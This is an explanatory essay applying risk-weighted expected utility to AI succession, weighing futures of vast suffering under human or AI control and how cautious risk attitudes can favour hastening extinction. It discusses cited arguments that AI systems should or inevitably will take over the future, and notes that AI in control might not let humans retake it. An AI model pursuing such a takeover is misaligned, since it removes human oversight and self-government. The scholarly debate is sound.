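# Risk-weighted expected utility and AI succession when vast suffering is possible under human or AI control

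## What is the choice, and which futures are at stake?

In AI succession, AI systems take over from humans in shaping the long-run future. Some philosophers and AI researchers welcome this. Others want to prevent it, or delay it until people understand much better what they would be handing the future to. Much of the case for caution rests on the worst possible outcomes, such as AI rulers who are indifferent to suffering, or successors who themselves suffer in enormous numbers. Risk-weighted expected utility, a decision rule developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, seems to suit this worry because it lets a chooser give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would.

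But humans might bring about futures just as bad. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) describes a billion years in which most people live in unremitting pain, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. His scenario doesn't involve AI. Someone who fears such a future has a reason to resist AI succession only if keeping humans in charge makes it less likely. Pettigrew argues that a strong enough fear may even be a reason to prefer that there be no long future at all.

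### Who decides

Human control means that humans keep making the decisions that shape the long run. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as humanity setting and pursuing its own goals, as it largely has throughout history, even when people believed that their goals came from a god. The definition is about who decides, so it includes cases where very few people decide very cruelly, such as Pettigrew's oligarchy.

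AI succession does not require human extinction. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) distinguishes people who would accept human extinction if something better followed from those who favour a "handover", in which humans survive in comfort while a superintelligent AI directs their civilisation. She reserves the word "successionism" for the extinction view. Both are AI succession in the wide sense, because AI systems are in control in both.

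Some futures are harder to classify as under human or AI control. Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the usual label covers only people who want AIs as separate heirs, and so hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who want to become the successors themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Whether a world of uploaded people is under human control depends partly on what "human" means, and no definition will satisfy everyone. For this choice, it matters more that uploaded people could flourish or suffer like any other population.

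### For and against succession

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller starts from a principle that few people reject: a generation should not benefit itself when later generations would lose far more, even if its choice also changes which people will exist. Serious global warming is the standard example. He argues that anyone who accepts this must also accept that a generation should greatly improve the lives of later ones when it would give up comparatively little. He answers the objection that lowering someone's welfare is worse than failing to raise it by arguing that when the choice determines who will exist, no particular person's welfare goes up or down, so we can only compare better lives with worse ones.

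People age, fall ill, want things they cannot have and treat one another badly. Well-designed artificial minds could live much better lives with less land and energy. Shiller concludes that once this is possible, humans should let their species end and leave its resources to their artificial successors. He rules out force. Humanity would dwindle over generations, and a few small human communities might remain for the sake of diversity. He leaves open whether letting humanity end is a duty or only the decent thing to do.

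Shiller's argument assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices such as cruelty. Given both assumptions, everyone knows beforehand how good each of the two outcomes would be, so the choice involves no risk. People who had to decide before anyone could check the successors' inner lives would not have that knowledge. Shiller concedes part of this, calling it "very reasonable" to doubt that anyone could ever know whether artificial minds had been created.

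The computer scientist Richard Sutton, best known for his work on reinforcement learning, argues more from prediction than from ethics. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or augmented humans is inevitable because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton adds that people should embrace the change with courage and pride. That is a separate claim, since an unavoidable event can still be a disaster, and Sutton told Patel that the possible outcomes range from good to bad.

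The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason for the warmer attitude in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias. Evolved creatures are wary of rivals and indulgent towards descendants, and he counts future AIs as literal Darwinian descendants because they inherit human culture, though not human DNA. Daniel Faggella, in *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, an episode of his interview series, wants more than a descendant. He looks for a "worthy successor", an intelligence that deserves to steer the future.

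Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps but was still uneasy. He pointed out that the Nazis were humans, and that nobody would calmly hand power to a new generation of Nazis just because they were family. He meant this as an objection to trusting AIs just because they are our offspring, and it also applies to Hanson. It applies equally to trusting future humans just because they are human. Sutton made a similar point when he said that humanity's record has not been very good and that this makes him more open to change.

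Teslo sees a problem with succession even if the AI is kind and nobody suffers. She asks what democracy would mean in a civilisation whose direction people no longer decide, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, objects to the impartial accounting on which a case like Shiller's depends. An agent that cared equally about every sentient creature, he writes, would accept its own replacement by any system that produced slightly more wellbeing. He proposes that an agent should multiply each being's wellbeing by its connectedness, which is the share of the agent's own pattern of memories, relationships and traits that the being carries, and add up the products. On this formula a human has little reason to care how happy a race of strangers would be, though AIs with a long shared history with people could count for a good deal. So the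 dispute with Shiller starts with what makes a future valuable, before risk comes into it.

*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) focuses on worst outcomes. It argues that artificial entities cannot understand fear, joy, suffering or love, that they will therefore always be close to turning psychopathic, and that humans, despite their flaws, remain the best hope as leaders. The premise that no AI could ever understand suffering is much stronger than anything researchers have established. Even if it is true, the ability to feel pain and love did not stop the people who ran history's slave economies and death camps. An argument from the worst case has to compare the worst cases on both sides and how likely each is.

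### Expected utility and the weight of the long run

The standard way to make that comparison is expected utility. It starts with a number for each possible outcome, the outcome's utility, which in moral applications measures how good the outcome is from an impartial point of view. To score an option, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the outcome will come about if one takes the option, and adds up the results:

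EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) has an example that measures utility in years of human life. A donation for malaria nets has a 90% chance of saving ten young children, who each live another 70 years, and a 10% chance of doing nothing. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 700 + 0.1 × 0, or 630 life-years.

Longtermists, who hold that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future, think sums like this one nearly always favour the far future. The idea goes back to Derek Parfit, who ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would rank them the other way.

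Pettigrew supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain 10 billion people throughout. Peace then leads to 10 billion billion years of human life. A war that kills 99% of people leaves some 80 million survivors, and if their descendants need a thousand years to recover, the war destroys a little under 8,000 billion life-years. A war that kills everyone destroys more than 9 billion billion, over a million times as many.

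With stakes that large, even a tiny change in probability can determine which option has the highest expected utility. Pettigrew imagines a second donation, to a fund that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion. Multiplying that by 9 billion billion life-years gives 9,000 expected life-years, about fourteen times the expected yield of the nets. Expected utility therefore ranks this donation first, even though it will almost certainly make no difference. By the same arithmetic, any choice that even slightly shifts the odds between AI succession and human control would outweigh nearly everything else people could do now.

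However, the sum counts each year of life as a gain. If a billion years of misery followed, the survivors' recovery would be a catastrophe, so longtermists need reasons to think that a long future would be good. Pettigrew finds two in their work. First, both the number of people and their average welfare have grown over history. Second, longtermists work on the quality of future lives as well as on survival, so they can hope to make a miserable future less likely, given that there is a future.

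### Four futures

Four kinds of future are enough to state the problem. To measure their value, Pettigrew assigns one unit of utility to each year that a person lives at an extraordinary level of wellbeing, assigns zero to non-existence, and assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. His model covers only human pleasure and pain, but the same scale can be applied to AI systems if they can feel pleasure and pain.

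| Future | Under human control | Under AI succession | Utility in Pettigrew's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 10 billion people at a time live superbly for a billion years | Conscious AIs, free of disease and cruelty, live superbly for as long | 10¹⁹ |
| Modest | Humanity lasts a billion years with happy, mediocre and miserable lives mixed together, or a much shorter time with happier ones | Conscious AIs lead dull lives that are just worth living | 10¹¹ |
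| Empty | Humans die out and nothing that can feel replaces them | Busy machines without consciousness outlast the last human | about 0 |
| Suffering-filled | An oligarchy keeps billions of people in torment for a billion years | AI rulers do the same to humans, or conscious AIs suffer in vast numbers | −10¹⁹ |

The sizes of the gaps between these futures matter as much as their ranking. A great future is a hundred million times as valuable as a modest one, so on this scale a modest future is very close to an empty one. Pettigrew gives extinction within a century a utility of 10⁴ instead of zero, because the last generations still have lives, but the difference is negligible next to the other figures. It is a substantive assumption that the suffering-filled future is as bad as the great one is good. Some people think pain can be worse than pleasure can be good, and they would give the suffering-filled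 future an even lower utility.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a far greater scale than any so far. The term can cover a future that contains vast suffering but even more happiness. The narrower danger that matters for the choice between human control and AI succession is a future with so much suffering that its total value is below that of an empty future.

Welfarism is the view that a world is good or bad only through how well or badly the lives in it go for those who live them. If welfare requires experience, then a world where nothing has experiences has the same value as bare rock. Such a world is empty in this sense even if AI systems in it are building cities, proving theorems and sending probes to other stars. Sutton, who asks people to take the point of view of the universe and to be proud of a new age of design, might well disagree. So might a welfarist who thinks that a being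 can fare well by getting what it wants without feeling anything. Hendrycks leaves open whether wellbeing is pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else.

Shiller's assumption that artificial minds can be conscious therefore makes a great future under AI possible. It also makes possible a future in which the AI successors suffer, because a mind that can be happy can presumably be unhappy as well. Someone certain that no machine will ever feel anything can rule out that second future, but has to regard human extinction followed by AI rule as an empty future at best.

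Teslo's comfortable handover does not fit neatly into the table. Pettigrew's scale would rate it as great if the people in it were happy enough, because the scale does not count the loss of self-government. Those who share Teslo's objection would need a different measure of value, which might rate the same world as modest at best.

### A choice without repeats

One common reason for trusting expected utility is that luck evens out over many repetitions. A donor who paid for malaria nets a thousand times would save close to 630 life-years per donation on average. This reason does not apply to handing over the future to AI, because there would be no other handovers to make up for a bad one. If AI systems came to direct the long run and things went badly, humans could take back control only if the systems allowed it or humans could overpower them. Expected utility has other defences that do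 not depend on repetition.

Human control can also lead to irreversible outcomes. Extinction is permanent, and an oligarchy with good enough surveillance and weapons might be nearly so. But as long as humans govern themselves tolerably well, they can choose succession later, when they know more about the successors. A bad succession may leave nobody able to choose again. The difference is smaller in the gradual succession that Shiller describes, because a generation that disliked the results could stop the process partway, though its power to do so would shrink as the human population did.

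## How does risk-weighted expected utility score a gamble?

Pettigrew introduces the rule with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who cares only about pleasure and gets the same amount from every new species she sees. She can visit one of two nature reserves. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks these are equally likely. With one unit of utility per species, Leighton Moss has an expected utility of 50 and Shapwick Heath has 49, so expected utility favours Leighton Moss. Yet Sheila doesn't seem foolish if she gives up one expected species to avoid an even chance of seeing nothing new.

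Buchak set out risk-weighted expected utility (REU) in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) to allow for choices like this one. She keeps Sheila's probabilities and utilities unchanged and adds a risk function, which represents how much the chooser cares about what happens in better cases compared with worse ones.

### From the worst outcome up

*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) compares a dull, stable job, worth 4 units of utility for certain, with a job at a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's.

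The same total comes out if one starts from the worst case and adds improvements. Anyone who joins the start-up gets at least 1. There is an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more than that, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a final 1:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

REU keeps this sum but puts each of the probabilities through the risk function r first. If the utilities run from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, and Pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as uᵢ, then:

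REU(option) = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function r turns any probability into a decision weight between 0 and 1. It gives an impossible benefit no weight, so r(0) = 0, and a guaranteed benefit full weight, so r(1) = 1. Pettigrew also requires r to be continuous and strictly increasing, so a more likely benefit always gets more weight.

For someone whose risk function is r(x) = x², the start-up scores 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10. The stable job still scores 4, because an option with only one possible outcome scores that outcome's utility whatever the risk function, so this person should keep the stable job. Someone whose risk function is the square root of x gives the start-up 4.88 and should take it. The two people can choose differently even if they agree on every probability and utility.

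The sum includes the worst utility at full weight, even if it is negative. A gamble with an even chance of −10 or 10 scores −10 + r(0.5) × 20. That is 0 for someone who maximises expected utility and −5 for someone with r(x) = x².

### A weight for each outcome

It is often easier to see what the rule does by giving each outcome its own weight. With three outcomes, one can multiply out the brackets and collect the terms for each utility:

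REU(option) = [1 − r(p₂ + p₃)]u₁ + [r(p₂ + p₃) − r(p₃)]u₂ + r(p₃)u₃

So the weight of an outcome is r of the probability of doing at least that well, minus r of the probability of doing better. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains the equivalence with a picture. Both formulas measure the area under the same staircase, and one cuts it into horizontal strips while the other cuts it into vertical ones. For the start-up, the weights are:

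| Outcome | Utility | Probability | Weight if r(x) = x² | Weight if r(x) = √x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1 | 0.20 | 0.3600 | 0.1056 |
| Moderate success | 4 | 0.50 | 0.5500 | 0.3467 |
| Great success | 6 | 0.29 | 0.0899 | 0.4477 |
| Amazing success | 7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1000 |

The weights in each column add up to 1, so the score always falls between the worst utility and the best. If r is strictly increasing, every weight is also positive, so improving any possible outcome raises the score. Even a very cautious chooser therefore puts some value on improving the best case.

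An outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. With r(x) = x², an outcome with a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.75 if it is the worst possibility, 0.25 if it is the best, and 0.55 in the middle position it has here. Expected utility gives it 0.5 in any position. Easwaran also confirms that adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option scores highest, so the ranking of options doesn't depend on which outcome has a utility of zero.

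### Convex, linear and concave risk functions

Shapwick Heath scores 49 for Sheila on any risk function. Leighton Moss scores 0 + r(0.5) × 100. She should choose Shapwick Heath if r(0.5) is below 0.49, which requires only a little caution. Among risk functions of the form r(x) = xᵏ, any k above about 1.03 is enough.

The next table shows how much caution larger values of k imply. Each entry is a number of species, and seeing that many for certain would be exactly as good as having the stated chance of seeing 100 and otherwise seeing none.

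| Risk function | 80% chance of 100 | 50% chance of 100 | 10% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰·⁵ | 89.4 | 70.7 | 31.6 |
| x | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| x¹·⁵ | 71.6 | 35.4 | 3.2 |
| x² | 64 | 25 | 1 |
| x²·⁶ | 56.0 | 16.5 | 0.3 |

Pettigrew describes k = 1.5 as only moderately risk-averse. Someone with that attitude would choose 72 species for certain over an 80% chance of 100, or 4 for certain over a 10% chance of 100. Readers can test their own attitude by asking what certain number they would accept in place of each gamble.

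When k is above 1, the risk function is convex, so its graph curves upwards and lies below the straight line from 0 to 1. As a benefit becomes less likely, the weight the chooser gives it falls proportionally faster than its probability. Buchak calls such a person risk-avoidant. When k is below 1, the function is concave, its graph lies above the straight line, and the person is risk-inclined. When k is 1, r(x) = x and REU is the same as expected utility.

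Some accounts swap the first two labels. The review of Buchak's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews links concave risk functions with risk aversion and convex ones with risk-seeking, though its own example of a risk-averse chooser uses r(p) = p², which is convex. Buchak's papers consistently pair convex with risk-avoidant. The labels are easy to confuse because the shapes have the opposite meaning for utility functions. An expected utility maximiser who dislikes gambling with money must have a concave utility function.

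Not every risk function is convex or concave throughout. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) mentions that researchers usually assume people overweight small probabilities of both very good and very bad outcomes. Such a person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance, and their risk function would have to be concave over some probabilities and convex over others.

### Caution without diminishing utility

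Expected utility theorists explain why people avoid gambles by saying that each extra unit of a good is often worth less than the one before. A second million pounds, for example, changes a life less than the first did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses two coffee drinkers to show why this can't be the whole explanation. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys the second cup as much as the first but would risk a guaranteed cup only for a large possible gain. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none.

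For the first drinker, one cup is worth 1 and two cups are also worth 1, so the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 and she rightly refuses it. For the second, two cups are worth 2, so the coin flip has an expected utility of 1, and expected utility gives her no reason to refuse. A convex risk function gives her one, because r(0.5) × 2 is then less than 1. To fit her preference to expected utility, a theorist would have to say that her second cup is worth less to her than her first, which she would sincerely deny. *Buchak on risk and rationality*, a post on the M-Phi blog, makes the same point with money: preferring a certain £50 to a coin flip for £100 seems rational even for people who value every pound equally.

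Explaining all caution by diminishing utility also has strange consequences at high stakes. The encyclopedia cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about an expected utility maximiser who, however rich or poor, would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110. This person is only mildly cautious about that bet, but the theorem shows that they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount, no matter how large.

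Sheila's case rules out diminishing utility by stipulating that her two hundredth species pleases her as much as her first. Pettigrew's scale for the long-run future also rules it out, because each extra year of excellent life adds the same utility. Anyone who uses that scale and is still cautious about gambling with the future therefore needs a risk function to represent the caution. People who think that extra happy lives add less and less value disagree with Pettigrew about utilities rather than about risk.

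### The Allais choices

In Sheila's case, a defender of expected utility could at least get the right choice by assigning her different utilities. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices for which no assignment of utilities works. In both, the chooser holds one random ticket in a 100-ticket lottery.

| Gamble | 89 of the tickets | 10 of the tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
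| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer A to B because A guarantees them a million. Most also prefer D to C because the chance of winning is about the same in both and D's prize is five times as large.

Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of $1 million be a, and the utility of $5 million be b. Under expected utility theory, preferring A to B means that a is greater than 0.89a + 0.1b, so 0.11a is greater than 0.1b. Preferring D to C means that 0.1b is greater than 0.11a, which contradicts this. A and B pay the same on the first 89 tickets, as do C and D, so those tickets cancel out when expected utilities are compared, and both choices reduce to the same choice about the other 11. The general rule, called the sure-thing principle, is that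 if two options have the same result in some cases, the preference between them should depend only on the remaining cases.

REU can fit both preferences. Take r(x) = x² and suppose that $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, so a = 1 and b = 2. Then:

- A scores 1.
- B scores r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.1) × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.
- C scores r(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121.
- D scores r(0.1) × 2 = 0.02.

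A beats B and D beats C. With this risk function, that pattern holds whenever $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million. People who value every dollar equally can also show this pattern, but they need a more convex risk function, such as r(x) = x²·⁵.

The explanation is that losing one ticket matters more when it introduces the possibility of ending up with nothing. When r(x) = x², lowering the chance of winning something from 100% to 99% reduces the decision weight by 0.0199, more than nine times the 0.0021 reduction when the chance falls from 11% to 10%.

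Some defenders of expected utility reply that the table leaves out regret. Someone who wins nothing in gamble B would regret turning down a certain million, so that outcome is worse than winning nothing in gamble D. With the outcomes described that way, the preferences no longer conflict with expected utility. The encyclopedia reports two worries about this reply. If theorists may always redescribe outcomes to fit the preferences, expected utility rules out hardly anything, and the redescriptions can commit the chooser to preferences about impossible things. The reply is plausible for people who expect to feel regret, but it doesn't help with someone who would feel none and still prefers A and D.

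### From Quiggin's theory to Buchak's

The formula is older than Buchak's book. In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed "anticipated utility", in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. Economists now have a family of such rank-dependent theories, including the later version of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. Easwaran calls Quiggin's and Buchak's formulas formally identical, but says Quiggin's is a descriptive account of how people choose, while Buchak's is a normative account of how they may rationally choose.

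Buchak adds that in anticipated utility the weighting function represents optimistic or pessimistic beliefs that depart from the known probabilities. On that reading, a cautious Sheila acts as if the migration had probably started, although she knows the chance is even, and someone could fairly tell her to correct the mistake. On Buchak's reading, Sheila correctly believes that the chance is one half, and she cares more about how the trip goes if she is unlucky. Buchak also holds that all the value is in the possible outcomes, and the risk function determines how much each of them counts. Sheila therefore doesn't treat risk as a bad thing in itself, to be weighed against seeing the birds.

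### Why more than one attitude is allowed

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, imagines someone choosing between music school and law school. Music school gives her a 10% chance of a successful career worth 10 units of utility, and law school gives her a 99% chance of one worth 1 unit. Failure in either is worth 0. Music school has the higher expected utility, at 1 compared with 0.99. With the risk function r(x) = x², law school scores 0.98 and music school 0.1, and law school would still score higher if musical success were worth 90 units.

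According to Buchak, how much the person values each career and how likely each is don't determine what she should do, because she also needs a strategy for getting what she values. That strategy has to balance prudence, which means making sure that the worse possibilities are not too bad or too likely, against venturesomeness, which means making sure that the better ones are very good. Buchak thinks each person may decide how to trade these off, since no argument shows that avoiding a poor life matters more than having a chance at a wonderful one, or the reverse. Averaging by probability is one way to make the trade, but Buchak sees no special reason to prefer it.

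Defenders of expected utility argue that rationality requires principles like the sure-thing principle, and that averaging follows from them. So the disagreement is largely about whether everyone must follow those principles. Buchak replaces the sure-thing principle with weaker conditions and proves that anyone whose preferences meet them acts as though maximising REU. Those preferences determine a single set of probabilities, a single risk function, and utilities that are fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit. An observer could therefore tell, in principle, how much of a person's caution comes from diminishing utility and how much from the risk function.

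Differences in attitude to risk have the largest effect when a choice comes only once and the worst outcomes are far worse than the others. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails with a certain $4. Two people who value money the same way may disagree about a single flip. Over a long series, though, the flips will almost certainly average close to $5 each, and people will choose them unless their attitudes to risk are wildly different. Handing over the future to AI happens only once, like the single flip, so people who agree on all the facts and values could still disagree about it.

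Buchak thinks a person's attitude to risk can be rational, in the sense that their preferences are consistent, and still be unreasonable. A woman who never drives because she might have an accident, and so gives up many good things, can have consistent preferences, but she gives too much weight to the worst case. It would also be unreasonable to choose law school over music school with a 98% chance of success as a musician, or to choose music school with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

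Buchak tentatively suggests that it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit of reasonable caution. The better half gets a weight of r(0.5) and the worse half gets the rest, so a ratio of five to one means that r(0.5) = 1/6. For a function of the form xᵏ, that makes k about 2.6. With this k, Sheila would choose 17 species for certain over her even chance of 100. With k = 2.5, which is slightly less cautious, the worst 1% of possibilities gets 2.5% of the weight, the worst 5% gets 12%, and the worst half gets 82%.

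Buchak calls the figure very speculative. Her evidence is a 1993 study by Nord, in which people gave the worse-off half of a group roughly this much extra weight in a hypothetical choice about medical outcomes. That study concerned fairness between people, so it supports a limit on attitudes to risk only if attitudes to risk and to fairness should match. As k grows without limit, r(x) shrinks towards 0 for every probability x below 1, and REU approaches the rule of judging an option by its worst outcome alone. Buchak considers that rule unreasonable because it gives no weight to venturesomeness.

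Buchak's limit fixes the risk function at only one point, so it leaves open much of how the function weights very unlikely best and worst outcomes. The functions r(x) = x²·⁶ and r(x) = x/(5 − 4x) are both convex, and both give r(0.5) ≈ 1/6. If an option has a one-in-a-million chance of its best outcome, the first function gives that outcome a weight less than a billionth of its probability, while the second gives it about a fifth of its probability. The functions differ much less for a one-in-a-million worst outcome, which gets about 2.6 times its probability under the first and 5 times under the second.

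## How can this rule favour hastening human extinction?

Pettigrew imagines a donor with a large sum of money who wants to do as much good as possible. The donor can keep the money, which preserves the status quo, or give it to one of two invented charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the risk of extinction and tries to improve the lives of future people. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Pettigrew doesn't say how it would do this, because he asks only how the donor should rank the three options.

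The ranking depends on the utilities of the four futures, which are the same as before, and on how likely each future is:

| Future | Utility | Probability under the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Modest | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Suffering-filled | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Pettigrew assumes these probabilities to make the problem concrete. He thinks the modest future is by far the most likely because it can come about in so many ways. He makes the great future a hundred times as likely as the suffering-filled one, a concession to longtermists, who expect human welfare to keep rising.

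The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by v, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by v. The probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion to their current values, so the Happy Future Fund multiplies each by 1 + v/0.99 and the Quiet End Foundation multiplies each by 1 − v/0.99.

The text describes v as one in ten thousand, but the formulas use 1/10⁵, which is one in 100,000. The formulas must be right, because Pettigrew also reports that the Happy Future Fund adds about one billion units of expected utility. A shift of one in 100,000 adds 1.001 billion, while a shift of one in ten thousand would add ten billion. The order of the options is the same with either value.

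### The donation under expected utility

Under the status quo, the great future contributes 10¹⁴ to the expected utility and the suffering-filled future subtracts 10¹². The modest future adds a little under 10¹¹, and extinction adds 100. The total is about 9.9 × 10¹³, nearly all of it from the great future.

The Happy Future Fund makes every future except extinction slightly more likely. The extra chance of a future filled with suffering lowers expected utility by about 10 million units, but the extra chance of a great future raises it by about 1,010 million. The Quiet End Foundation makes extinction slightly more likely instead, which lowers expected utility by about a billion units. Expected utility theory therefore ranks the Happy Future Fund first and the Quiet End Foundation last.

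### The donation under a convex risk function

Now suppose that the donor is moderately cautious, with the risk function r(x) = x¹·⁵. Pettigrew reports that the order reverses: the Quiet End Foundation comes first, the status quo second and the Happy Future Fund last. He doesn't print the scores, but they follow from his figures:

| Future | Probability | Weight if r(x) = x¹·⁵ | Contribution to expected utility | Contribution to REU |
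|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | +10¹⁴ | +3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Modest | 0.99 | 0.985 | +9.9 × 10¹⁰ | +9.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Extinction within a century | 0.01 | 0.015 | +100 | +150 |
| Suffering-filled | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −10¹² | −1.5 × 10¹² |
| Total | 1 | 1 | +9.9 × 10¹³ | −1.1 × 10¹² |

The Happy Future Fund now gains about 4.8 million units from the great future and 1.5 million from the modest one, and loses 15.2 million from the suffering-filled one. This puts its score about 8.9 million below the status quo and the Quiet End Foundation's about 8.9 million above it.

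The rule favours extinction here mainly because it gives a very unlikely great future almost no weight. The weight of that future falls to about 1/316 of its probability, which is enough to reverse the order even if the suffering-filled future keeps its ordinary weight of one in ten million. The donor's fear of the worst case plays a smaller part, because the weight of the suffering-filled future rises by only half.

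A longtermist could accept that a person may choose holidays or careers cautiously but deny that caution belongs in moral choices. Pettigrew replies that consequentialism, the view that the best acts are those with the best outcomes, specifies how good each outcome is but not how to pursue good outcomes under uncertainty. If the theory of rational choice lets people pursue their own ends cautiously, he sees no reason why moral choice should need a different theory. A moral choice would then combine the chooser's own attitude to risk with utilities that measure how good the world is. He also argues that morality may require even donors who are comfortable with risk to be cautious on behalf of the people affected.

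### Where the order flips

To see how cautious the donor must be, let p be the chance of the great future and s the chance of the suffering-filled one, and suppose that the two are equally far from zero in utility. With r(x) = xᵏ, the great future has a weight of pᵏ and the suffering-filled future has a weight of 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, which is very close to ks when s is tiny.

Preventing extinction multiplies both probabilities by 1 + e, where e is a very small number. The weight of the great future then grows by about ke × pᵏ and the weight of the suffering-filled future grows by about ke × s. The factor ke is in both, so the donation lowers the score when

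pᵏ < s

With p = 10⁻⁵ and s = 10⁻⁷, the condition is that 10⁻⁵ᵏ is less than 10⁻⁷, so k must be greater than 1.4. Including the modest future, which also becomes more likely when extinction becomes less likely, raises the tipping point to about 1.41. These thresholds are calculated from Pettigrew's figures; he states the result for k of 1.5 and above. A donor at the tipping point would accept about 38 species for certain in place of an even chance of 100. The tipping point is well below Buchak's tentative limit on reasonable caution, a k of about 2.6.

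The same arithmetic gives the tipping point for other chances of a suffering-filled future, keeping everything else as it is:

| Chance of a suffering-filled future | Tipping point from pᵏ < s | Tipping point including the modest future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in a million | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.4 | 1.41 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.6 | 1.94 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.8 | about 229 |

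Any convex risk function of this form favours extinction if the great and suffering-filled futures are equally likely. If the suffering-filled future has only a one-in-a-billion chance, no reasonable risk function does, because the modest future, though worth little on this scale, is likely enough to outweigh the danger by itself. So the argument depends on a chance of vast suffering that is very small but not negligible, and someone who puts that chance at one in a billion rather than one in ten million can reject the conclusion without rejecting the decision rule.

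### Pettigrew's checks

Pettigrew varies several of his assumptions to see whether the Quiet End Foundation still beats the Happy Future Fund.

He first considers whether the great future might be further above zero than the suffering-filled future is below it. The great future may contain great art, science and philosophy, which are good in themselves as well as for the pleasure they give, while nothing in a miserable world would be bad in the way that they are good. With k = 1.5, he finds that the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead as long as these extra goods don't multiply the value of the great future by more than 2.5. With k = 1.6, it stays ahead even if they multiply it by 8. Direct calculation puts the limits slightly higher, at about 2.9 and 9. A small increase in caution offsets a large increase in value because the weight of the great future shrinks so quickly as k grows.

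Counting animals and artificial minds doesn't strengthen the case for the Happy Future Fund. If counting them multiplies every utility by the same number, the ranking of the options stays the same. If it leaves the utility of extinction unchanged, because the additional minds would exist only in a long future, the Quiet End Foundation's advantage grows. Pettigrew adds that humanity might go on treating other minds badly, as it does in factory farms, where animal welfare has fallen while human welfare has risen.

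He next tries other values for the chance of extinction in place of his one in a hundred, which he calls conservative. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at one in six, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at one in fifty when Pettigrew was writing. For k of 1.5 or more, the rule favours the Quiet End Foundation whatever the chance of extinction. This is because a higher chance of extinction reduces p and s by the same proportion, so pᵏ falls faster than s. Ord's figure lowers the tipping point only from 1.41 to 1.40. The result also holds when v ranges from one in ten million to one in a hundred.

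The result is much less stable when some of the money goes to making the future better. Pettigrew assumes that if the Happy Future Fund can spend money this way, the Quiet End Foundation can too, so he gives both charities the same improvement. He multiplies the chance of the great future by 2n and that of the modest future by n, leaves the chance of the suffering-filled future unchanged, and then rescales all three to add up to 1. Since the modest future has almost all the probability, this approximately doubles the chance of a great future and approximately divides the chance of a suffering-filled one by n.

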